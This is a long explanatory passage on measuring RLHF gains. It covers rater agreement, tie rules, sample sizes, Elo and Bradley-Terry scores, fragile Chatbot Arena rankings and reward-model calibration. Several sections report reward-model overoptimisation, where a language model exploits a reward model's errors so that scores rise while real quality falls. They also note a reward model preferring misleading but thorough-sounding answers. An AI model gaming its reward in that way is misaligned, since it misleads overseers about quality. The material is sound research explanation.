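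The margins of error for InstructGPT are 95% confidence intervals, while those for summarisation are single standard errors and need to be roughly doubled to be comparable. The summarisation raters' apparent advantage over the researchers (77% against 73%) is smaller than the statistical uncertainty in the difference.

Harder comparisons also lower agreement. In the summarisation study, researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same RLHF model, and about 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement reached about 95%. Anthropic's 63% comes from about 320 comparisons, which its researchers suspected were unrepresentative because their reward model also did several points worse on them than on the full data.

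InstructGPT's unscreened held-out raters agreed with one another more often than the screened raters did, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. The held-out raters may have had easier comparisons or more similar tastes, so a higher agreement rate doesn't show that a group judges better.

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes summarisation data in which 22 raters split 11 to 11 over two summaries about a road trip, while all 22 chose the same summary in a pair about dating a married man. They attribute such differences in agreement largely to how much the summaries differ in quality.

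They also trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons. The set with the lowest agreement gave clearly the worst results, but a set with a range of agreement levels gave the best, ahead of the set with the highest agreement. A developer who collects only easy comparisons will report high agreement but may train a worse reward model.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Agreement rates can also give a rough idea of how often raters pick the better answer. Suppose every comparison has a better answer, and each rater independently picks it with probability $p$. Two raters agree when both are right, which has probability $p^2$, or when both are wrong, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. So the agreement rate $A$ is

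$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

for raters who do better than chance. With $A = 0.726$, $p$ is about 0.84. A perfect judge would therefore agree with one of these raters only 84% of the time. Likewise, a model that gave the better answer to every prompt would have a measured win rate of 84% instead of 100%.

Agreement between raters is also a fairer standard for reward models than 100% accuracy. InstructGPT's reward models predicted raters' choices with 72% accuracy, about as well as another rater would have.

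The derivation makes three assumptions, and each can fail. One is that $p$ is the same for every comparison. InstructGPT's 85% win rate over plain GPT-3 casts doubt on this, because it slightly exceeds the derived ceiling of 84%. Raters probably make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better.

Uneven difficulty also changes the estimate of accuracy. Suppose raters always pick the better answer in 45% of comparisons and choose at random in the rest. They would still agree about 73% of the time, but they would pick the better answer only about 73% of the time, not the 84% that the formula gives. In general, if $p$ varies between comparisons, the same agreement rate implies an average $p$ below 84%.

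The summarisation data allow a rough check of the formula. A single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters did so 77% of the time. If $p$ were the same for every comparison and for both raters and researchers, the majority should have reached about 78%. If raters were certain on some comparisons and chose at random on the rest, a majority vote would not have improved agreement. The formula therefore seems a fair approximation for those summaries, though the researchers gave no margin of error for the improvement.

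Another assumption is that raters make their mistakes independently. If two raters both believe the invented statistic about homes with several pets, they will both choose the wrong reply, and their agreement will make them look more accurate than they are.

The last assumption is that the same answer is better for everybody. If two raters want different things from a reply, both can judge correctly by their own standards and still disagree.

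### What raters disagree about

Yeh and colleagues looked for the reasons behind disagreements in Anthropic's data. They sorted the data by how many of eight leading reward models agreed with the original label, then drew 40 comparisons from each of four groups. Three raters judged each comparison and explained their answers.

The researchers read these explanations to identify why raters disagreed. In 37% of cases, raters had different thresholds for what was good enough. In 29%, they used different criteria, and in 28% the request itself was a matter of taste, such as where to go on a trip. Mistakes accounted for only 2%.

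Mistakes were much more common where all eight reward models contradicted the original label, which happened in about 7% of the dataset. When the new raters also rejected that label, the researchers attributed the disagreement to a mistake in 64% of cases. In one comparison, a user who already liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, but the original rater chose the reply that suggested board games again. Careless choices occur, but in this sample they explain few of the disagreements between attentive raters.

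"Helpful" can mean different things to different raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that one person may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. When judging replies to the owner of the cat and the new dog, these three could prefer an explanation of animal behaviour, a reassuring reply and a day-by-day plan, respectively. A win rate averages over these interpretations without showing how many raters held each one.

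Repeating a comparison won't reveal that a rater interprets the criteria differently than the researchers intended, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will still answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking raters how they understood the criteria and testing statistically whether different groups use them in the same way. Defining "helpful" more precisely in the instructions would also help.

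### Asking the same person again

Test-retest agreement separates differences between people from inconsistency within one person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test with people who judged pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT requests. Only one answer in each pair drew on the person's own details.

Ten of these people returned after three days and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it only slightly better.

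The pattern makes sense, but the sample is small. Even if we treat the 75 judgments as independent, the 95% interval for the overall rate is about 57% to 77%. The interval for the 29 slight preferences is about 41% to 74%, which overlaps widely with the interval for strong preferences.

All 75 first judgments favoured one answer over the other, but on the second occasion people could also call the answers about the same, which counted as a change. Across the study, 18% of judgments were ties. If the repeat session had a similar share, people choosing at random would have matched their first choice about 41% of the time, rather than 50%. Slight preferences may therefore contain more information than 58.6% suggests.

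On the same set of comparisons, people should, on average, agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with each other. But the 68.0% self-agreement rate is lower than the 72.6% agreement between InstructGPT's training raters, so the two tasks can't be directly comparable. The treatment of ties may explain part of the gap. Some people may have remembered their first choices, which would have raised the self-agreement rate.

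The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on strong preferences. This test is cleaner, but its accuracy figure doesn't apply to the weak preferences that make up much of ordinary use.

### Judgments without a stable preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings don't reflect a preference. They draw on decades of survey research, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They looked for similar behaviour in two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful various prompts are.

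Researchers used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. The similarity threshold was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 is the closest match. Two ratings counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

These rates don't all measure changes of mind. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other, so different ratings could be correct. For the three pairs whose prompts had the same meaning, 16.7% of judgments differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

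The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. The average difference across all 683 pairs was 23.7 points, although four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15. For both to be true, the inconsistent pairs would have to differ by almost 60 points on average. Yet the average was 35 among the inconsistent pairs that the researchers examined most closely.

The researchers closely examined 44 cases in which someone had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once, and sorted them into four categories.

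| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Fault in the rating process | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

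The examples show that large reversals happen even when the item hasn't changed. But all 44 cases came from pairs that already counted as inconsistent, so we can't conclude from the table that 57% of ratings don't reflect a preference. The categories also depend partly on the researchers' view of the content. The researchers assume that nobody has a real preference about a greeting, so an inconsistent rating of one almost automatically falls into the first row.

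Inconsistency could still affect the overall result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency shifts the results in one direction instead of averaging out. But someone who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent, which could also explain why the more consistent raters gave higher ratings. The researchers did not test whether removing the less consistent raters would produce a better reward model.

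One objection is that statistical models such as Bradley-Terry can already handle inconsistent choices, because they expect a rater to choose the weaker answer some of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks one answer 75% of the time has a weak preference worth learning from. But they oppose treating this person like someone who has no preference, or someone who reacts only to the wording, because each case requires handling the data differently.

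They argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, which persisted among raters who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content. They also answer the objection that human feedback will matter less as developers turn to automatic checks and synthetic data, pointing out that people still judge safety and helpfulness. They agree that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in other datasets or how much it affects finished models.

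This evidence bears only indirectly on helpfulness. PluriHarms is about harm, and both datasets use scores rather than comparisons. A rater could give an answer 80 one day and 60 the next while still preferring it to the alternative. Ghafouri and colleagues think that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Stability is most doubtful for close comparisons and questions of value.

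Collecting every judgment twice would be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small set of items, but they do not say how many repeats would be enough. In a study that reports a win rate, raters could see some pairs again after a few days, with the answers in a new order. The researchers could then report how often the raters' choices changed, separately for strong and slight preferences.

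## Turning judgments into a win rate or rating

Researchers usually summarize raters' choices as a win rate, which requires a rule for counting ties.

### Ties

In Meta's comparison of Llama 2 with ChatGPT, Llama 2 won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. With that many ties, the win rate can depend heavily on how they are counted.

| Rule for ties | Calculation | Llama 2's win rate |
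|---|---|---|
| A tie is not a win | 360 / 1,000 | 36.0% |
| A tie is half a win | (360 + 157.5) / 1,000 | 51.8% |
| Ties are left out | 360 / 685 | 52.6% |
| A tie counts as a success | 675 / 1,000 | 67.5% |

The models were nearly level, but a 36% win rate looks like a defeat and 67.5% looks like an easy victory. Only the two middle rules treat both models the same way, so that Llama 2's and ChatGPT's win rates add up to 100%.

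Those two rules give different results when one model is well ahead. With 500 wins, 300 ties and 200 losses, the win rate is 71% if the researcher leaves ties out and 65% if each tie is half a win. If $t$ is the share of ties and $w$ is the win rate without them, counting ties as half gives

$$0.5 + (1-t)(w - 0.5)$$

so every tie pulls the result towards 50%. This is the better rule for estimating how much difference training made across all requests, because a tie is a request on which the rater saw no difference. Leaving ties out answers a narrower question, namely which model people prefer when they have a preference.

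In some studies, raters must choose one answer even when they see no difference, as in Google's comparison of human and AI feedback. If raters choose at random between equally good answers, each model wins about half of those comparisons, so a forced-choice win rate is closer to one that counts each tie as half a win. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately lets readers apply whichever rule they need.

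### How many comparisons are enough

A win rate from a sample of comparisons will differ somewhat from the true rate. If a model wins a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent comparisons, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For a 55% win rate in 400 comparisons, the margin of error is 4.9 points, so the interval only just excludes 50%. Halving the margin requires four times as many comparisons.

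When planning a study, a researcher can work backwards from the smallest gain worth detecting. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and to require an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (80% power). For a true win rate $p$, this requires

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed to tell it from 50% |
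|---|---|
| 52% | About 4,900 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 190 |
| 73% | About 35 |

A very small study would be enough to detect a gain as large as InstructGPT's over its supervised baseline, but detecting a small difference between two good models takes thousands of comparisons.

Studies that are too small also tend to exaggerate the gains they find. With 200 comparisons, a model has to win about 57% of them for the result to be statistically significant. If the true win rate is 55%, every significant result in the model's favor overstates it.

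The margins that Ouyang and colleagues report roughly indicate the size of their evaluation. A margin of 2 points around 73.4% corresponds to about 1,900 independent comparisons, and the 4-point margin around InstructGPT's 78% win rate over the FLAN model corresponds to about 400.

### Several judgments on the same prompt

These calculations assume that each comparison is independent. Five raters who judge the same two answers to a prompt don't provide five independent comparisons. If one answer contains an obvious mistake, all five will probably choose the other.

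Suppose each prompt gets $m$ judgments, and the correlation between two judgments on the same prompt is $\rho$. The number of judgments needed grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With five judgments per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so a study that would need 780 independent comparisons needs about 1,720 judgments, spread over 344 prompts. At this correlation, the judgments on one prompt provide at most as much information as 3.3 independent ones, however many raters there are, so the study needs at least about 234 prompts.

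The same problem arises within a conversation. In the Anthropic data, Bai and colleagues recorded about four comparisons per conversation, all from one person on one subject. If those judgments also had a correlation of 0.3, the study would need 1.9 times as many as if they were independent.

One solution is to bootstrap whole prompts or conversations to calculate the interval. The researcher draws prompts at random from the data, with replacement, keeps all the judgments for each one, and recalculates the win rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the results shows how much the win rate depends on which prompts happened to be in the sample.

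Extra judgments still help show which of two particular answers people prefer. But a claim that a model is more helpful in general covers requests nobody has tested, so adding new prompts helps more in evaluating that claim than adding new raters.

### Converting a win rate into an Elo difference

Researchers often report ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A win rate $p$ corresponds to a rating difference of

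$$D = 400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Win rate | Elo difference | Where the win rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | Two equal models |
| 57% | 49 | Anthropic's model against professional writers |
| 71% | 156 | InstructGPT against GPT-3 with a good prompt |
| 73.4% | 176 | InstructGPT against its supervised baseline |
| 85% | 301 | InstructGPT against plain GPT-3 |

The same gain in win rate adds more Elo points when the win rate is already high. Going from 50% to 57% adds 49 points, while going from 85% to 92% adds 123. Uncertainty is magnified in the same way, so the margin of 3 percentage points around InstructGPT's 85% becomes a range of about 263 to 346 Elo points.

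The Elo formula and the Bradley-Terry formula describe the same curve in different units. A reward model's scores use powers of $e$, so a lead of $\Delta r$ gives odds of $e^{\Delta r}$ that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. An Elo lead of $D$ gives odds of $10^{D/400}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$D = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\Delta r \approx 174\,\Delta r$$

A one-point lead in reward therefore corresponds to a lead of 174 Elo points, or a 73% win rate. Bai and colleagues consider the three measures interchangeable in principle, but to avoid confusion they use Elo for crowdworkers' choices and reward scores for the reward model's predictions. Multiplying by 174 only changes the units, so when a reward model predicts a 174-point lead, people may still prefer the higher-scoring model by less than that, or not at all.

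Elo differences also don't carry over reliably from one study to another. When Bai and colleagues rated models of several sizes that had not yet been through RLHF, they found smaller gaps than an earlier Anthropic study had found between similar models. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but thought the raters might also have changed, or might have come to expect more after working with better models.

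### Testing the Bradley-Terry assumption

Any rating that puts several models on one scale assumes that the gaps between them add up. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out how strong this assumption is. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model requires them to prefer A to C about 78% of the time, not just more than half the time.

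InstructGPT's win rates over the FLAN and T0 models, described earlier, were about nine points lower than predicted by multiplying odds from comparisons with the supervised baseline. InstructGPT beat that baseline 2.76 to 1. FLAN won 29.8% of its comparisons with the baseline, so the baseline beat FLAN 2.36 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives a prediction of 6.5 to 1 for InstructGPT over FLAN, or an 87% win rate. The same calculation for T0 gives 88%.

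Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Each of the three models' win rates against the baseline has a 2-point margin of error, which gives each prediction a margin of only about 1.6 points. Each gap is therefore roughly twice the combined margin of error.

One set of prompts might suit FLAN better than another. Ouyang and colleagues present all these results as performance on requests from OpenAI's customers, so the prompts seem to come from the same general source. But the samples could still differ, and the wider margins of error on the direct comparisons suggest that those used fewer prompts.

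Ties are another possible cause, because raters could mark them. Suppose a fifth of comparisons ended in ties and each counted as half a win. If the Bradley-Terry formula held for the other comparisons, the predictions would fall to about 84% and 85%. To explain the whole gap, ties would have to make up about 40% of comparisons, even those between the best and worst models. If ties counted as non-wins, FLAN's 29.8% wouldn't mean that the baseline won the other 70.2%, so the original calculation would be wrong.

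The gap could also arise without any ties. Suppose the models did equally well on 40% of prompts, and the formula held exactly on the rest. InstructGPT would then beat each of FLAN and T0 about 79% of the time, close to the actual 78% and 79%. This shows how a formula that works on each prompt can fail for the averages, though it doesn't establish that the prompts divided this way.

Nor does the mismatch show that the raters' preferences were contradictory, since all the comparisons put the models in the same order.

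### The argument for win rate as the basic measure

Zhang and Ranganath argue that a form of win rate is the only measure of a model that preference data can justify without further assumptions. Such data contain prompts, answers from two sources, and a record of which answer people chose. Zhang and Ranganath set two requirements for any score based on these data.

Preference-consistency covers the simplest case, with one prompt and one answer each from the model and the baseline. The score must go up when people become more likely to prefer the model's answer. Prevalence-consistency requires each case to count in proportion to how often it occurs. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, its score must be the average of the two answers' scores with those weights. The same applies to the prompts and to the baseline's answers.

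They prove that only one kind of measure meets both requirements:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, $y_0$ is the baseline's answer, and $h$ is any increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate. If $h$ converts the probability to log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the result is the average reward, apart from a constant.

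The choice of $h$ can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, and another has a 99% chance on half the prompts and a 20% chance on the other half. The first model has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% against 59.5%. The second has much higher average log odds, because going from 60% to 99% raises the log odds more than dropping from 60% to 20% lowers them. The theorem doesn't determine which $h$ a developer should care about.

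Some common measures can't substitute for a win rate. One is how often, in a fixed set of pairs, a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the other, because the model may rarely write either answer. Zhang and Ranganath also show that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate, so they recommend measuring win rates during training and using them to choose which version of the model to keep.

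The argument depends on accepting the second requirement. Someone who worries about rare but disastrous answers may want a measure based on a model's worst performance, but averaging in proportion to frequency rules out such a measure. The theorem also takes the prompts, baseline and raters as given. A developer with other evidence, such as whether the advice worked, has good reason to use it.

The choice of baseline matters less if the Bradley-Terry model holds, because Zhang and Ranganath show that the best possible model against one baseline would also be the best against every other. Without that assumption, training a model to beat one baseline can make it do worse against another.

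### How public voting sites rank models

Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, applies these methods to votes from the public. It later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena first used online Elo ratings, which change after each vote, and later switched to Bradley-Terry scores. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) explains that Elo gives recent results more weight, which makes sense for chess players who improve, while the Bradley-Terry method weights every vote equally and assumes that the models don't change. The site still rescales the scores to look like Elo ratings.

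The site chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Beating a strong model therefore raises a score more than beating a weak one, and two models can be ranked even if voters never compared them directly. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a tie counts as one win and one loss, while each ordinary vote counts double. This is the same as counting a tie as half a win for each of the two models. One reference model has a fixed score of 1,114, and the other scores are relative to it.

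According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it joins the leaderboard. Against evenly matched opponents, 1,000 independent votes give a win rate with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, or 22 Elo points. Models whose ratings differ by less than that may be ranked in the wrong order.

A leaderboard, like other comparisons between developers' models, doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Its inferred rankings also rely on the assumption that failed to predict InstructGPT's direct results.

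### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Trying every combination would take too long, so they used an approximation to find the most influential votes. They then removed those votes and recalculated the scores exactly. Every ranking change they report is therefore real, but the method can miss others.

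| Data | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, the top two models were both versions of GPT-4. The second-placed version had lost one vote each to the models ranked 43rd and 45th, and removing those two votes put it first. The Bradley-Terry method weights such upsets heavily. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up.

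The result is less alarming than it may sound, because Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes. Removing two at random would very rarely change the order. The top two models were also nearly identical and almost tied, so neither was clearly the best. The basketball result suggests that any ranking with close competitors can be this sensitive.

However, the researchers found that rankings based on confidence intervals also changed, sometimes so that a model was no longer the sole leader. They attribute MT-bench's stability to its expert raters and carefully written questions. MT-bench also compares only six models, and a larger gap between the top two would make its rankings more stable regardless of vote quality.

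People can also manipulate the rankings. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of about 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings.

### Selecting the best score

In April 2025, a special version of Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick appeared on the site. The site's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version to appeal to human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the public version to the site, released more than 2,000 vote results and announced changes to their policies.

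Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a wider critique, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, based on about 2 million votes. They found that some developers could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits its own models to the site, and they disclose this.

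Choosing the highest score introduces an upward bias, because the top score reflects luck as well as quality. Suppose a developer tested 27 identical versions of a model, each with a margin of error of 20 Elo points. On average, the highest score would be about 20 points too high, enough to make one version appear to win 53% of comparisons against an equal one. That error could change the order at the top of a leaderboard, but it is much smaller than InstructGPT's 176-point gain over its baseline.

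Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Both scores had margins of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not surprising. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Some of the second gap may reflect a real difference in quality, in which case users benefit if the developer releases the better version.

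The paper's simulation is harder to interpret because the paper reports in one place that testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50.

The researchers also found that developers had unequal access to data from Chatbot Arena. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. To test whether training on this data helped, they trained a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena Hard, whose requests resemble the site's, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. A higher rating may therefore partly reflect adaptation to the site's users.

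Models that leave the site cause another problem. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. If visitors' requests change over time, a retired model's votes reflect different conditions from a new model's, but the Bradley-Terry method treats them the same.

LMArena disputes parts of the critique in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It calls one claim unsupported by evidence and says the site shows the best models more often, whichever company made them. It also defends private testing as a way for developers to learn what to release, and promises to publish the score of any model that becomes public. Willison objects that this doesn't address the selection problem, since a developer can still test dozens of versions and release only the one that scored best.

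The rules that Arena (2026) published in April allow a preliminary score for an unreleased model if the developer provides access for at least 30 days and promises to release the model within two weeks of the score's publication. This ties the score to a model that people can use, but a score chosen from many still partly reflects luck. Singh and colleagues propose publishing the score of every version tested and setting a public limit, such as three private versions at a time. Another remedy would be to discard the votes used to choose a version and calculate its public score from new ones.

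## Replacing human raters with reward models and model judges

Measuring a small gain precisely takes thousands of human judgments, so developers often have a model choose between answers instead. They use either a reward model or a model judge, which is a general language model prompted to compare two answers. Meta used both to track Llama 2 during RLHF, and NVIDIA's team used model judges to measure the 2025 gains on Arena Hard. These results are evidence about human preference only if the model chooses roughly as people would.

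### Accuracy and calibration

The simplest test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which people have judged but which were not used to train it. Accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the answer people chose. Because raters disagree, even the best possible accuracy is well below 100%.

Accuracy doesn't reflect the size of the gap between two scores. It is the same whether a reward model puts the slow introduction of cat and dog 0.1 points ahead or three points ahead. To measure calibration, which takes the gap into account, a researcher groups the comparisons by gap, $\Delta$, and checks whether the accuracy in each group matches the Bradley-Terry prediction, $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. If people choose the higher-scoring answer only 75% of the time when the gap is two points, instead of the predicted 88%, the reward model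 is overconfident, and people will report a smaller gain than a two-point rise in reward during training implies.

Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were very well calibrated when trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and slightly underconfident when trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together. They concluded that a rise in reward can predict how often people will prefer the trained model, as long as those people resemble the crowdworkers and the scores stay within the range tested.

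RLHF makes it hard to stay within that range because it is meant to raise the scores. The researchers' final reward model was 74% accurate on answers from their starting model, 70% on answers that an earlier reward model had picked out of several candidates, and 67% on answers from RLHF models. They took the decline as a sign that good answers are harder to tell apart. A developer who measures accuracy on old comparisons will therefore tend to overestimate how accurate the reward model is on the newest model's answers.

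Bai and colleagues also used a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, in which researchers had decided in advance which answer was better. Their reward model scored 86%, while another laboratory had reported an average human score of 75%. Anthropic's researchers wrote the test and also instructed the crowdworkers whose choices trained the reward model, so it may have learned their standards better than an outsider would. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that it has better judgment than people in general.

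In three comparisons, the reward model confidently scored the worse answer higher. In each, the better answer was an admission of ignorance, while the worse one sounded thorough but was misleading. The worst error was on the question about US presidential elections, for which the researchers had written the misleading answer themselves. The reward model had trained only on answers written by models, which may explain the error. Three errors barely affect an accuracy figure, but reinforcement learning favours high-scoring answers, so a mistake that is rare in a test can become common in the trained model's answers.

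### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means training so far against a reward model that its score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Bai and colleagues looked for it by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then ran RLHF with one model and used the other only to score the same answers.

The two reward models agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the language model had begun to exploit errors specific to that reward model. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

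This method can't detect errors that both reward models share, a limitation the researchers acknowledged. For example, raters in both halves of the data may have liked replies with broken web links. Both models would then reward such links, and their scores would rise together. Agreement between the scores is therefore only weak evidence that a gain is real.

In one study, crowdworkers compared versions of a model from different points in a training run. They preferred the later versions by a wide margin, but the size of the gain did not match the reward model's predictions.

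Tracing the whole curve with human judgments would be expensive because each point needs a large sample. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

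They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite, so the language model itself doesn't change. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

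Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at the beginning, and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimisation counteracts it. Both constants have to be estimated separately for each method. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best place to stop:

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n sampling. The true gain peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and falls to zero at $d = 5$. The KL divergence for this method is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so reaching the peak means choosing from about 1,400 answers per prompt.

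The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not produce a better model at any given distance from the starting model, but the researchers warned that this result could depend on their settings.

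Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, the highest-scoring answers will be partly good and partly lucky, so the true gain will be smaller than the proxy predicts. But under Gao and colleagues' assumptions about the noise, the true gain will keep growing. Since the gold score fell, either the noise behaves differently or the proxy makes systematic mistakes that the language model can exploit.

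*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. The study used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In a simplified model, they proved that the true gain can't exceed roughly

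$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

Moving further from the starting model helps only until the KL divergence from it, $K$, reaches about $\log(pM)$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to show which answers are better.

To test this, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold score each time. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the peaks very well. Plain $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well, so the sharply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

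The pattern remained when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. But they tested only best-of-n sampling and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, and did not train a language model against the proxies.

In all these experiments, a model replaced the human rater. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues turned this idea into a research tool, AlpacaFarm, which simulates human feedback for testing training methods. Simulated raters make large experiments affordable, but they may make the same errors as the reward models under test. If they do, the experiments will underestimate overoptimisation.

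### Reward-model benchmarks

Developers can now test a reward model on public benchmarks before training with it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares the main benchmarks, which differ in how many answers the reward model chooses from and in what counts as the right choice.

| Benchmark | Answers to choose from | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | An answer already established as better |
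| RM-Bench | 2 | An answer already established as better |
| RMB | More than 2 | Agreement with human or model judgments |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human preference | 2 | The vote of a Chatbot Arena visitor |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | Up to 32 | A program's check of the answer |
| RewardBench 2 | Usually 4 | An answer already established as correct or better |

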